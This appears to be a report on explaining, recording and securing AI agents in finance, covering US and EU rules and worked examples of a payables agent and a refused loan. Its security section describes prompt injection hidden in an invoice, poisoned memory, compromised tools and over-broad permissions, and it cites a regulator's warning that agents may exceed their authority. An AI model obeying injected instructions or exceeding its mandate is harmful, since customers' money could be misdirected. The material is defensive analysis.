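# Transparency, interpretability and security requirements for agentic AI systems in financial services

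## What AI agents do in finance and what has to be explained, recorded and secured

An AI agent is a system that uses a language model to pursue a goal over several steps by calling software tools. The language model reads and writes text, and a tool call is its request to outside software, such as a database query or a payment instruction. Banks, insurers, brokers and payment firms use agents to write code, gather documents for credit files, sort money-laundering alerts and answer customers. A few of these firms have begun to let agents act with little supervision.

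Financial firms had duties of disclosure, record-keeping and security long before they used AI agents. A lender has to give reasons when it refuses an application, a bank has to show where a payment came from, and both have to protect their systems from unauthorized access. Supervisors, the central banks and regulators that oversee these firms, now have to work out how these duties apply when software decides which steps to take in a task.

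Definitions of "agent" vary. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Finance* (Aldridge, An and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research literature, defines agents by autonomy in forming goals, adaptive learning and strategic coordination, and excludes trading programs that carry out fixed strategies. Much of what banks call an agent would not meet this definition. For questions of control, the looser definition is more useful, since a system can misdirect a payment even if it has never learned anything.

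### A payables agent at work

Suppose a bank offers its business customers an agent that handles supplier bills. One customer, a furniture maker, has authorised the agent to prepare payments of up to £10,000 to existing suppliers. The agent's mandate is this recorded authority, including its permitted actions, limits and conditions. A timber merchant emails an invoice for £8,400.

| Step | What the agent reads | What it decides | What changes |
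|---|---|---|---|
| Read the invoice | The emailed document | Which figures are the amount, the due date and the account number | Only the agent's working notes |
| Look up the supplier | The merchant's entry in the supplier register; past invoices | Whether sender and merchant are the same firm, and whether the account details agree | Nothing in the register, though the agent may store a note for next time |
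| Check the limit | The mandate and the month's payments so far | Whether £8,400 falls within its authority | Nothing |
| Propose the payment | Its notes from the earlier steps | Whether to propose, hold or ask a person | A draft payment appears in the bank's queue |

Someone at the furniture maker still has to approve the draft before any money moves. Comparing £8,400 with £10,000 is arithmetic, which ordinary software does more reliably than a language model. Here the model judges whether "Hartley Timber" on the invoice and "Hartley & Sons Ltd" in the register are the same company. It may also choose the order of work. Aldridge and colleagues describe a common design called ReAct, short for "reason and act", in which the model works out the next step, calls a tool, reads the result and repeats. With this design, the bank may never have written a rule that puts the supplier lookup before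 the limit check.

A small change to the payables agent in the last row of the table can greatly increase the risk. *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (Han, 2026) sorts agents by four levels of autonomy: assist, recommend, act with approval, and act autonomously. The payables agent recommends. If the bank lets it submit the payment once the customer has clicked "approve", it acts with approval, and if the bank removes the click, it acts autonomously. The language model could be identical in all three cases, but according to Han, the bank will need more evidence afterwards as the agent's autonomy increases.

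### Explaining, inspecting and recording one payment

Suppose the invoice carries a new account number and the agent proposes to pay into it. The furniture maker's bookkeeper asks why, and the agent replies that the merchant wrote in March to say it had changed banks. This reply is an explanation, which is a statement of the reasons for one decision, given to a customer, a firm or a supervisor. An explanation may be clear and courteous but still wrong. Faithfulness is the degree to which the stated reasons match what actually produced the decision, and a language model can write a plausible reason for a decision that was produced some other way.

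Interpretability is the degree to which a person can learn from the system itself why it produced a given output. The bank's risk staff could look for the reason without relying on the agent's own explanation, either by rerunning the case with the March letter removed to see whether the proposal changes or by examining the model's internal activity.

The audit trail is a time-ordered record that lets someone reconstruct the agent's inputs, tool calls, approvals and actions. For this payment, it might show that the agent opened the letter at 10:02, the register returned the old account number at 10:03 and the draft reached the queue at 10:04. It would not show which input determined the agent's decision.

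Transparency is broader and partly comes earlier. It means disclosing what a system is, what it is allowed to do and what it did to those entitled to know. Before any invoice arrived, the bookkeeper should have known that an agent would read it and could accept new bank details based on a letter.

Different people need these things to different degrees. A customer wants a reason short enough to dispute and a way to stop the payment. Interpretability and testing matter most to risk staff, who need to know how the agent behaves over thousands of invoices, including awkward kinds it has not yet received. An auditor checking the agent's actions months later needs a record that neither the agent nor its operators could have edited. A supervisor may ask for any of this, along with proof that the bank had reviewed it. Han makes a similar point about lending, where a record that satisfies an examiner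 may not satisfy a rejected applicant.

Regulators seem to care more about explainability than firms do, judging by their survey answers. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) draws on a survey of 352 financial firms and 130 regulators, conducted from October 2025 to January 2026. Of the regulators, 79% rated explainability as critical or important to their objectives. Half of the firms had adopted methods for explaining AI, and 37% were concerned about opacity as an operational risk. The questions covered all kinds of AI, including older models for which such methods are better established, so the answers probably overstate how far firms have adopted them for agents.

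### Why an agent is harder to account for than a credit score

A credit-scoring model takes a fixed list of facts about an applicant, such as income and missed payments, and returns a number. In a simple statistical model, staff can see how much each fact counted. Neural networks made that harder well before agents arrived, but even an opaque scoring model has one form of input, one output and one file that the bank can store and run again. Lenders often have little reason to replace such a model with an agent. In *Evolution of Financial AI*, Asaad (2026) argues that decision trees trained on repayment history, an older technique, may beat a language model at scoring, while a due-diligence review before an acquisition may call for an agent because it involves many linked steps. He also warns that those steps reduce transparency.

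In the payables example, the outcome depends on the model, what the register returned, the mandate and perhaps other agents, so no single component determines it. If the bank splits the work, one agent might read the invoice and pass a summary to a second, which proposes the payment. If the summary leaves out the new account number, the second agent could accurately report everything it received and still miss the fact that mattered. Han uses information theory to prove more generally that agents late in a chain cannot recover details of the case that earlier agents dropped, unless somebody kept those details in a record.

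The arrangement of the agents also affects the answer. Han ran 32 constructed cases in credit, trading, money-laundering control and portfolio management through a language model, both as a single agent and as ten agents in layers, with the model's randomness set to zero. Each arrangement gave the same verdicts every time, but the two agreed with each other on 16 of the 32 cases. The model was tiny by current standards, and the roles Han gave the ten agents partly steered the result, so the study doesn't predict how often the two arrangements would agree at a bank. Still, a bank that rearranges its agents may unintentionally change its lending policy.

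An agent can also handle the same invoice differently on different days, because a language model normally picks each next word partly at random. It might check past invoices before proposing a payment on Monday and skip that check on Tuesday. The effect depends heavily on the model. With no control over randomness, Han's small model gave its most common verdict in 83% of runs as a single agent and 74% as a group of ten. Two commercial models running on their supplier's servers were far steadier, departing from the usual verdict once in 320 runs and once in 960. One of those departures changed a clear credit approval to a referral because of a single past delinquency. A loan officer could have defended the referral, but it differed from the usual decision on the same file.

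Most financial firms rent their language models, and the supplier decides when to replace them. The furniture maker's bank could keep every instruction and every log and still be unable to rerun March's decision in September, because the model that made it may have been replaced. Han tested this with four releases of Anthropic's model Claude Opus, spread over 185 days. The second release matched the first on all 32 cases. The later releases may well have been better, but their agreement with the original verdicts fell to about 91%, and every changed verdict was more cautious, for instance "hold" instead of "buy". Different cases changed in the third and fourth releases, so the steady overall rate did not show which old decisions needed another look. Anthropic had also withdrawn the setting that let customers reduce the randomness.

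Ordinary credit models can fail in the same way. In Han's experiment on real credit data, a routine refresh of a scoring model moved one applicant's score by 0.0092, just enough to cross the lender's threshold, and the refreshed model could neither reproduce nor explain the earlier refusal. A lender can solve this by keeping the old model file, but a bank that rents its model doesn't have the file.

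British firms report relying heavily on outside suppliers for AI. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) presents a survey that the bank ran with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that outside suppliers accounted for 53% of the AI systems that firms classed as highly material, up from 35% two years earlier. 凤凰网财经's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news article that draws on the Financial Times, reports that only 24% of firms said they understood these outside systems in depth, and that 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' own assurances about security. Regulators and firms also disagree about who is responsible when a supplier's system goes wrong. In the Cambridge survey, 38% of regulators placed primary responsibility on the regulated firm, compared with 18% of firms.

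### Governance as a problem of evidence

Han's conclusion from all this is that governing financial agents is largely a matter of keeping enough evidence. Take one decision. Let R stand for the verification that the agent's authority calls for, and V for the verification that the firm can still supply when somebody asks. Han calls the shortfall the "verifiability gap":

G = max(0, R − V)

R rises with the authority the agent exercised and the standard applied by the person asking. V depends on explainability and reproducibility. Han defines explainability strictly, as a faithful link from the action back to the inputs, tool results and rules behind it. Reproducibility is the ability to reconstruct the process from preserved data, versions and tool responses. The formula does not include whether the decision was correct. The bank may have paid the right merchant the right sum and still be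 unable to show how the decision was made.

Han also expresses explainability as the share of relevant steps that the firm recorded, multiplied by how faithfully those records track what drove the decision. A bank could log every sentence of reasoning that the payables agent produced and still score zero if those sentences had no bearing on the proposals. A firm that doubts the stated reasons should therefore rely more on limiting what the agent can do, for example by requiring human approval above a certain sum. It can also keep fuller records of inputs, tool responses and handoffs between agents on its own, or preserve the exact model and settings, usually with the supplier's help. Because a supplier's update can reduce V overnight, and a yearly review could come months too late, Han wants firms to renew an agent's authority whenever the model, the arrangement of agents or the retained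 evidence materially changes.

The formula is more a way of keeping accounts than a measurement. Han does offer a version in bits, the units of information theory, but concedes that it sets only a necessary condition, because a firm can store any number of bits that are irrelevant to the decision.

Replay may not always be necessary. Auditors cannot rerun a human clerk's decision, so they rely on the clerk's notes, the documents and a conversation with the clerk. For most disputes over a timber invoice, the invoice, the register's reply, the approval and the payment itself would similarly be enough. Replay is worth the expense when people dispute the judgement, as with a refused loan or a money-laundering alert that an agent closed. Even then, a bank can usually still question the clerk who made a decision, but it may no longer have the same version of an agent to rerun.

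### How an attacker could get in

The payables agent is worth attacking because it reads documents from strangers and helps move money. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) lists the growing sophistication of agents among the developments making cyber and operational risks a more prominent threat to financial stability. It also refers to recent incidents that illustrated how hard agents are to control.

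In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material an agent reads, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. In the example, the obvious place to hide them is the invoice, which might contain a line telling the agent where to send the money. The attack works because a language model receives the customer's instructions and the merchant's document as one stream of text, and has no reliable way to distinguish instructions it should follow from text it should only read.

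Such an attack can last longer when the agent has memory. An attacker can get the agent to store false information, known as poisoned memory, which the agent later treats as fact. For example, a false note that the merchant has changed banks could sit unused for weeks before it causes the agent to pay a genuine invoice to the wrong account. Some agents are designed to keep information for a long time. Aldridge and colleagues describe a trading agent called FINMEM with a working memory and three long-term layers, which sort events by how long they are likely to matter. Auditors therefore need a trail that goes back further than a single payment and shows where each stored note came from.

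A compromised tool is one that an attacker has altered or replaced so that it returns false answers or does more than it should. If the supplier register returns the attacker's account number, the agent can follow every step correctly and still propose a fraudulent payment. The agent logs in to the bank's systems with passwords or digital keys. An attacker who steals these credentials can bypass the model and submit drafts under the agent's name, and the audit trail will wrongly attribute them to the agent.

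Excessive permissions, meaning any access beyond what the task requires, make all of these attacks worse. An example is the right to edit the supplier register when the agent only has to read it. The standard safeguard is least privilege, which means giving a system only the access its task needs. A successful injection might produce one bad draft if the agent has read-only access, but with editing rights it could change the merchant's bank details for all future payments.

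Firms can also place a runtime checkpoint, which checks an agent's proposed action before execution, between the agent and the payment queue. A plain program could compare the account number in the draft with the one in the register and block any mismatch. This would stop the crude injection but would not help if the register were compromised. Human oversight, meaning arrangements that let a person approve, stop or reverse what a system does, has a similar limit, because an approver who sees only the agent's summary of the invoice has nothing independent to check it against.

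The British survey suggests that firms are more likely to have AI policies than to monitor, test or review their AI systems. DIGIT reports that 94% of the firms that completed the full questionnaire had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring, tests for data leakage or periodic reviews of their systems. The current risk of criminals exploiting AI-related cyber threats at scale was rated high or severe by 57%, and 80% expected it to be high or severe within one to three years.

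### How far agents are in use

Estimates of agent use in 2026 vary, mostly because surveys cover different things. The Bank of England and the FCA heard from 196 firms, and 105 of them answered the detailed questions about agents. DIGIT reports that 80% of those 105 had deployed agents and another 14% planned to within a year. Most of this use supported human decision-makers. Some 46% had agents that could carry out actions within preset rules, 22% had agents that needed a person's approval for certain actions, and 2% (about two firms) had agents with broad autonomy. The most common uses were coding and office productivity. Even counting plans for the coming year, no more than 9% expected to use agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve customer outcomes. A payables agent that drafts a payment for approval is therefore close to current practice, while one that pays on its own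 would be rare.

The Cambridge survey, which is wider and somewhat older, found that 52% of its 352 firms were adopting agents, with 29% running pilots and 23% further along. Adoption was higher among financial technology companies (57%) than traditional institutions (45%). Participation was voluntary, the firms assessed themselves, and more than a third had 50 employees or fewer, so the figures are weak evidence about large banks.

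A June report by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit organisation, seems hard to reconcile with the British figure of 2%. According to CIO Dive, the report found that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those firms gave them autonomy. Cognetryx, a software vendor, says that what appears to be the same survey had 340 responses and was sponsored by Anjuna, a security company. The gap probably has more to do with different uses of the word "autonomy" than with differences between the firms. An agent that files documents within preset rules has some autonomy, and the British regulators counted such agents separately.

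Trade reports also cite a survey of 148 financial institutions by Wolters Kluwer (2026), which sells compliance software to banks. It found that 31.8% had AI or machine learning in production, and the company's summary puts a further 29.1% at the pilot stage. In the press release, an executive describes banks as "moving quickly to embed agentic AI", but the percentages cover AI and machine learning in general, so they don't show how many banks use agents. They are more useful for showing where banks hold back. Adoption was highest in risk management (35.1%) and fraud detection (31.1%), but only 12.2% in credit underwriting. Wolters Kluwer attributes the low underwriting figure to concerns about fair lending and model validation.

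## The United States: model risk guidance that leaves agents out

Model validation, one of the two concerns that Wolters Kluwer blames for the slow adoption of AI in underwriting, is part of model risk management, a bank's practice of testing, documenting, monitoring and challenging the quantitative models it relies on. The Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) publish joint guidance on this practice. On 17 April 2026 they replaced their 2011 guidance (SR 11-7) with a shorter text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2), which excludes AI agents in a footnote.

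Older legal duties to explain credit denials, keep records and supervise a brokerage's business still apply, and they now cover much of what model guidance might have covered for agents.

### What the guidance covers

The agencies define a model as a "complex quantitative method, system, or approach" that uses theories from statistics, economics or finance to turn data into numerical estimates. The 2011 definition did not include the word "complex", according to *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell. The new definition also excludes simple arithmetic and rule-based software that doesn't rely on such theories. A credit-scoring method is therefore a model, while a program that compares a payment with a limit is not. Even without the footnote, an agent would fit the definition poorly, because it mostly produces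 text and tool calls rather than numerical estimates.

The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Smaller banks may still need it if they use many complex models or do business outside ordinary community banking.

For the models it covers, SR 26-2 describes "effective challenge", meaning critical review by experts who know the subject, are independent enough to be objective and have the standing to get things changed. Validation, which assesses whether a model performs as expected, has three parts.

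The first is conceptual soundness, for which reviewers assess the model's design, assumptions and data and document their findings. When evaluating a model's theory isn't practical, the agencies offer "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" as alternatives. A bank could therefore justify using a neural network with evidence of which inputs drive its scores. However, the agencies don't name particular measures or specify how accurately they must reflect the model's workings.

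Outcomes analysis compares a model's outputs with what later happened, such as predicted defaults with actual ones. In lending, this works better for approvals than refusals because the bank never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Ongoing monitoring then checks whether the model's performance deteriorates as products, customers or markets change.

The agencies also describe an inventory of models with enough information to understand their risks, and documentation that helps a bank keep operating and track problems. They advise banks to learn about the design, development data and performance of models bought from vendors, but acknowledge that vendors may withhold code or data as proprietary.

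Much of this is looser than before. Sullivan & Cromwell point out that SR 11-7 called for a review of each model at least once a year, annual board approval of policies, and contingency plans for vendor models. SR 26-2 sets no fixed validation schedule and does not explicitly call for such contingency plans. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the change, also withdrew the agency's 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring.

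### Footnote 3

In the footnote, the agencies call generative and agentic AI models "novel and rapidly evolving" and place them outside the guidance. They add that a bank's risk management and governance practices should guide its choice of controls for any tool, process or system that the guidance doesn't cover. They also confirm that the principles still apply to traditional models and to AI that is neither generative nor agentic.

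Because of the third sentence, the exclusion is not an exemption. Sullivan & Cromwell read that sentence as leaving agents subject to the general risk-management expectations that apply to every bank. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, made a similar point at a meeting on 1 May. She said she expected other risk-management and governance practices to support the adoption of generative and agentic AI, according to Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks*.

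The guidance doesn't define "agentic", which matters when a bank combines old and new software. If an agent calls a conventional scoring model, the guidance covers the scoring model but not the agent. The bank would then have guidance on validating the calculation, but none on validating the software that chose its inputs.

Even for the models it covers, SR 26-2 is not enforceable. The agencies state that failure to follow it "will not result in supervisory criticism". In footnote 1, however, they keep the power to act on violations of law and on "unsafe or unsound practices" that stem from poor management of model risk.

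That power may be harder to use since August 2026, when the OCC and the FDIC adopted new standards for supervisory warnings and enforcement. Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks* reports that the regulators want examiners to concentrate on material financial risks rather than on process and documentation. Examiners may therefore be less able to criticize a bank for a missing audit trail before it contributes to a loss. In October the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked the regulators to scrap these policies, warning that they could obstruct oversight of AI risks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

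### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November 2026 with a framework for its examiners, announced in *Super Intelligence* (OCC, 2026). Following a recent executive order, the agency uses "super intelligence" for what it previously called artificial intelligence. In a footnote to the framework, the OCC (2026) notes that its model risk principles apply to other kinds of AI, so the new document is more relevant to generative and agentic systems.

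The OCC suggests classifying a system by the potential consequences of failure, its authority and the degree of human oversight, rather than by its technical sophistication. A simple rule-based agent that can start transactions could therefore pose more risk than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. Han similarly argues that a bank should need more evidence for agents with more autonomy.

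The framework has sixteen components, including testing, cybersecurity, and documentation and auditability. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes what a bank might document before deployment and after any material change:

- what the agent is and is not designed to do
- who or what may invoke it
- which data and systems it may access, and which actions it could take
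- when a person should review or suspend it

Together these amount to a mandate. The OCC also distinguishes a human "in the loop", who approves an action before it takes effect, from a human "on the loop", who monitors the system and can step in. The agency suggests treating an agent's permissions and tools as part of what an attacker could exploit.

Nearly all of these suggestions are worded with "may" or "could", and Morrison Foerster stresses that the framework sets no enforceable standards or supervisory expectations for banks. It is useful to a bank because it shows what an OCC examiner might ask, but it doesn't bind examiners at the Federal Reserve or the FDIC.

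Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, reports that the umbrella group for state bank supervisors has published a playbook of questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use. State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks, so the playbook could reach many lenders too small for SR 26-2 to matter much.

The US Treasury has also produced voluntary material. Its March 2024 report on AI and cybersecurity in finance proposed "nutrition labels" so that banks could see what data a vendor had used to train a model. In February 2026 the Treasury released a shared AI glossary and a risk framework for financial firms. The framework has 230 control objectives and is adapted from the general AI framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

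### Reasons for refusing credit

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits discrimination in lending and gives refused applicants a right to know why they were refused. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) implements it through Regulation B. A lender generally has 30 days from receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. If the lender refuses a consumer, it must either give the specific principal reasons or explain the right to request them. Saying only that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or didn't meet internal policy is not enough.

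The bureau's official commentary adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored. This makes faithfulness a legal requirement, but a limited one. The lender doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant, and according to the commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. Regulation B also doesn't require the lender to disclose that it used an agent, whereas EU law gives some applicants a right to an explanation of an AI system's role.

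The CFPB amended Regulation B in April 2026, effective 21 July. Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026) describes three principal changes. The bureau removed provisions supporting liability for disparate impact, which arises when an apparently neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group. It also narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and restricted special-purpose credit programmes run by for-profit lenders. The duty to give reasons is not among the changes.

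The amendments could still affect how lenders test agents. Without regulatory provisions on disparate impact, a lender has less reason to check whether its agent disproportionately refuses members of a protected group. Dropping those checks would be risky, though. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* cautions that courts may not accept the bureau's interpretation.

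In circulars from 2022 and 2023, the CFPB applied the notice rules to complex algorithms. It said a lender can't excuse a vague notice on the grounds that its model is too opaque to explain, and can't pick the closest item on the bureau's sample form if that item doesn't reflect the real reason. The circulars interpret the law and create no duties of their own, so withdrawing them would not remove the duty to give specific and accurate reasons.

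### Brokerage records and supervision

Brokerages must separately comply with Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which sets how long they must preserve required records, commonly three or six years, and in what form. A firm can store electronic records in a format that nobody can rewrite or erase. Under amendments adopted in 2022, it can instead use a system that logs every change and deletion, so that the original can be recreated.

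The SEC calls this second option an audit trail, but it is narrower than an agent's audit trail because it shows only who altered a stored record and when. A brokerage could preserve a file as Rule 17a-4 requires even if the file never included many of the agent's tool calls. The rule covers business communications, so a firm would ordinarily have to keep an agent's messages to customers. It is less clear whether the agent's working notes count, so a cautious firm would keep them too.

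The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry's self-regulatory body, requires firms under Rule 3110 to maintain a supervisory system reasonably designed to achieve compliance with securities laws and FINRA's own rules. This duty still applies when a firm uses an agent. In its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report*, published in December 2025, FINRA warned that agents may act without human approval or exceed the user's intended scope and authority. It also noted that multi-step reasoning can make outcomes hard to trace or explain, which complicates auditing.

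FINRA suggested that firms consider how to monitor an agent's access to systems and data, where to require human review, how to track its actions and decisions, and how to restrict its behaviour. For generative AI more broadly, it described storing prompts and outputs and recording which model version was in use at the time. The report creates no new legal requirements, but a brokerage without such records would struggle to show that it had supervised an agent.

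### One refused loan

Suppose a nurse applies to a large American bank for a $20,000 personal loan. She works at two hospitals and uploads payslips from both. An agent reads the payslips, orders a credit report and fills in the fields for the bank's scoring model. It enters the $3,100 a month she earns at one hospital but omits the $1,600 from the other. The agent then runs the model, which returns a score of 641. The bank's threshold is 660, so it refuses the loan.

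The scoring model correctly processed the figures it received, so a validator could examine it and find no fault. SR 26-2 still covers the agent's mistake indirectly, because the Federal Reserve and the other agencies treat input quality as part of a model's risk. The bank could test that quality by comparing the figures the agent entered with the original documents for a sample of applications.

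The bank also has to tell the nurse why it refused her. If income lowered her score the most, the bank might choose "income insufficient for amount of credit requested", a phrase from the CFPB's sample form that would describe a factor the model scored. But the agent may have read the second payslip and rejected it because it couldn't find a matching bank deposit. "Unable to verify income", another phrase on the form, would then be more accurate. If the agent overlooked the page, neither phrase would reveal the error, although the first might prompt the nurse to complain.

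The scoring model's output doesn't show which of these cases occurred, so the bank needs a record of which documents the agent opened, what it extracted and what it passed to the model. Asking the agent for its reasons afterwards would not replace that record.

| Duty or expectation | Records that would answer it |
|---|---|
| Regulation B: give specific, accurate reasons | The score, the factors that lowered it, and a trail linking each input to its source document |
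| Regulation B: keep the application file, generally for 25 months in consumer lending | The application, payslips, credit report, other recorded information used in the evaluation, and the refusal notice |
| SR 26-2: validate the scoring model (not enforceable) | The inventory entry, validation report, outcomes analysis and tests of input quality |
| Safe and sound management of the agent | Its mandate, permissions, model version, test results, tool calls and human approvals |
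| SEC Rule 17a-4, if a brokerage makes the loan | Required account records and communications, stored in a compliant form |
| FINRA Rule 3110, if a brokerage makes the loan | Written supervisory procedures and evidence that staff followed them |

The brokerage rules would not apply to the nurse's bank loan. They could apply if she borrowed from a broker against her shares.

Regulation B's retention rule may be the most useful of these for reconstructing what the agent did. It covers written or recorded information used in evaluating an application, which seems to include the income figure the agent extracted. It doesn't clearly require the bank to record every step, so a bank that never logged the agent's handling of the second payslip might have no record of it to retain.

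### Whether agents should have been left out

The agencies say they excluded agents because the technology changes too quickly. SR 11-7 lasted fifteen years, while the four model releases that Han compared spanned about six months. Detailed tests written for one generation of agents could soon be useless, and banks might keep performing them just to satisfy examiners. The American Bankers Association welcomed the new guidance, saying it makes room for responsible innovation.

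*Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion column in American Banker, agrees that applying SR 11-7 rigidly to language models created uncertainty and slowed careful deployment. But it criticizes the exclusion because the agencies removed the old framework without providing another. Examiners will still ask how a bank monitors, tests and challenges its agents, and the bank will have to answer without knowing what they consider adequate. The column adds that SR 11-7 assigned each model an owner and an independent validator, which is harder to do when one agent's output feeds the next.

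SR 26-2 is a set of general principles with no validation schedule, so rapid change is a weaker reason to leave agents out than it would be for a detailed rulebook. Most of the principles would make sense for an agent, such as stating its purpose, having independent experts challenge it, and watching for deterioration. Outcomes analysis and vendor validation would need more adaptation. Singapore's supervisor, by contrast, included agents in its AI guidelines. The OCC's November framework also weakens the case for waiting, since the agency dealt with rapid change by calling the framework a "living document" and planning regular updates.

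Harker (2026) doubts that banks need a new standard, arguing in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have tools to make sure AI systems operate safely. Pape (2026) reports in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* that state attorneys general want Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies, which left agents out of their model risk guidance.

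*US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (The Financial Express, 2026) reported in June that regulators were asking banks, in writing and in conversation, how they used AI, but were not yet being prescriptive. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) cited six people who said that by October regulators were stepping up efforts to contain AI risks. Such private questions may help supervisors learn, but they don't give other banks a standard to follow.

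A public consultation could help to produce one. In April the OCC announced that the three agencies planned to issue a request for information "in the near future", covering model risk management and banks' use of generative and agentic AI. On 9 July, *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), from the consultancy Charles River Associates, still described the request as planned. As of early December 2026, there was no public sign that the agencies had issued it.

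## The European Union: the AI Act and the digital resilience regulation

The European Union already has binding laws that apply to AI agents, while American regulators are still deciding how to treat them. The AI Act, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), regulates AI systems mainly according to their use. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights over automated decisions about them. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers the technology that financial firms depend on, including technology they rent from other companies. EU lawmakers drafted all three laws before banks used many agents.

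### Which financial uses are high-risk

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, and an annex lists the uses that qualify. Two are specific to finance. One is assessing individuals' creditworthiness or giving them a credit score, though systems that detect financial fraud are exempt. The other is assessing risk and setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance.

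The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, interpret these categories but are not binding. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reported in *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026) that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, but there was no public sign of one by early December.

Under the draft, a system that assesses only companies is outside the credit category, even when an owner personally backs the company's loan. Sole traders count as individuals unless the system uses only business data. The European Commission also excludes credit it considers inessential, such as margin loans for trading, premium credit cards and holiday loans. The draft leaves out systems that only value collateral, monitor borrowers after a loan is made, or set an interest rate using a score from elsewhere.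 The interest-rate exclusion is odd because the same annex treats pricing in life and health insurance as high-risk.

The fraud exemption covers only systems whose main purpose is to detect fraud. A tool that spots forged payslips is exempt even if its results later feed into a credit assessment. Money-laundering checks are not exempt, but they fall outside the category unless the bank links them to a credit assessment.

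The insurance category has no fraud exemption. It includes private long-term care cover and the life insurance that lenders sell with mortgages, but not motor insurance, home insurance or the handling of health claims.

### When an agent calls a scoring model

If the nurse from the American example had applied to a bank in Lyon, with the same figures in euros, the scoring model would clearly be high-risk. The agent reads her payslips, fills in the fields and calls the model, but it doesn't score anyone.

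The AI Act exempts some systems that do minor work within a high-risk use, such as performing a narrow procedural task or preparing material for someone else's assessment. Sorting documents into fixed folders would normally qualify. The exemption does not cover systems that profile people, which means using personal data to evaluate things like their economic situation.

The European Commission assesses a system with several parts by their combined purpose and joint outputs. If these materially influence a decision about a person, the parts count as one high-risk system. The draft extends this principle to agents whose linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose. The nurse's agent would almost certainly count as part of such a system, because it left out €1,600 of monthly income and passed the lower figure to the scoring model. An agent that only filed her payslips might be exempt if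 the bank could actually separate it from the scoring.

The draft is less clear about how broadly this applies. Under a literal reading of another paragraph, no component of an agentic system is exempt, even if the system serves no high-risk purpose. The treatment of a fraud checker called by a lending agent is also unclear. The checker is exempt by itself, but the bank might have to include it when assessing the whole system.

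Adding an agent might change the classification, although adding a human reviewer would not. Hogan Lovells' *AI regulation in financial services* notes that it can be unclear whether a system is covered when it combines statistical techniques with automated inference. Some lenders use scorecards so simple that they may not count as AI. A bank that puts a language model in front of such a scorecard could bring its lending process under the high-risk rules for the first time.

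Most of the duties fall on the provider, which is the firm that develops a system, or has it developed, and then sells it or puts it into use under its own name. The deployer is the firm that uses it. A bank that builds its own lending agent is both. A bank that rents a general-purpose system and adapts it for credit scoring can also become the provider, because it has changed the system's intended purpose. The system's supplier can't avoid the high-risk rules just by prohibiting credit scoring in its terms of service if its marketing promotes that use.

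### What the duties would require of an agent's records

If the Lyon bank's agent is high-risk, these duties affect what the provider and the bank have to record.

| Duty in the AI Act | What the records would need to contain |
|---|---|
| Automatic logging (Article 12) | Events that help to identify risks and monitor the system, such as documents opened, figures extracted and calls to the scoring model |
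| Information for deployers (Article 13) | Instructions covering the agent's purpose, accuracy, known limits and oversight, and how to collect and read its logs |
| Human oversight (Articles 14 and 26) | Who reviewed the case, what they saw and whether they overrode or stopped the agent |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) | Test results, the agent's permissions, failed or blocked tool calls, and changes to its memory |
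| Retention (Articles 19 and 26) | The logs under each firm's control, for at least six months |
| Explanation to the affected person (Article 86) | The role the system played and the main elements of the decision |

Much of the right-hand column is an inference, because the Act doesn't mention tool calls. Article 12 lists specific items to log only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. A bank might therefore log only the application and the score and consider the duty met. In the nurse's case, those logs would miss the error, which happened between the application and the score. Logging so little would also be hard to reconcile with the purpose of the logs, which includes identifying situations where the system may present a risk.

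Article 15 requires resilience against outsiders who exploit a system's weaknesses to alter its outputs. That describes prompt injection well, although the article does not name it as it does other attacks, such as corrupting a model's training data. A provider would need evidence that it had tested for prompt injection. A log of successful actions alone would not show attempts that the system had blocked.

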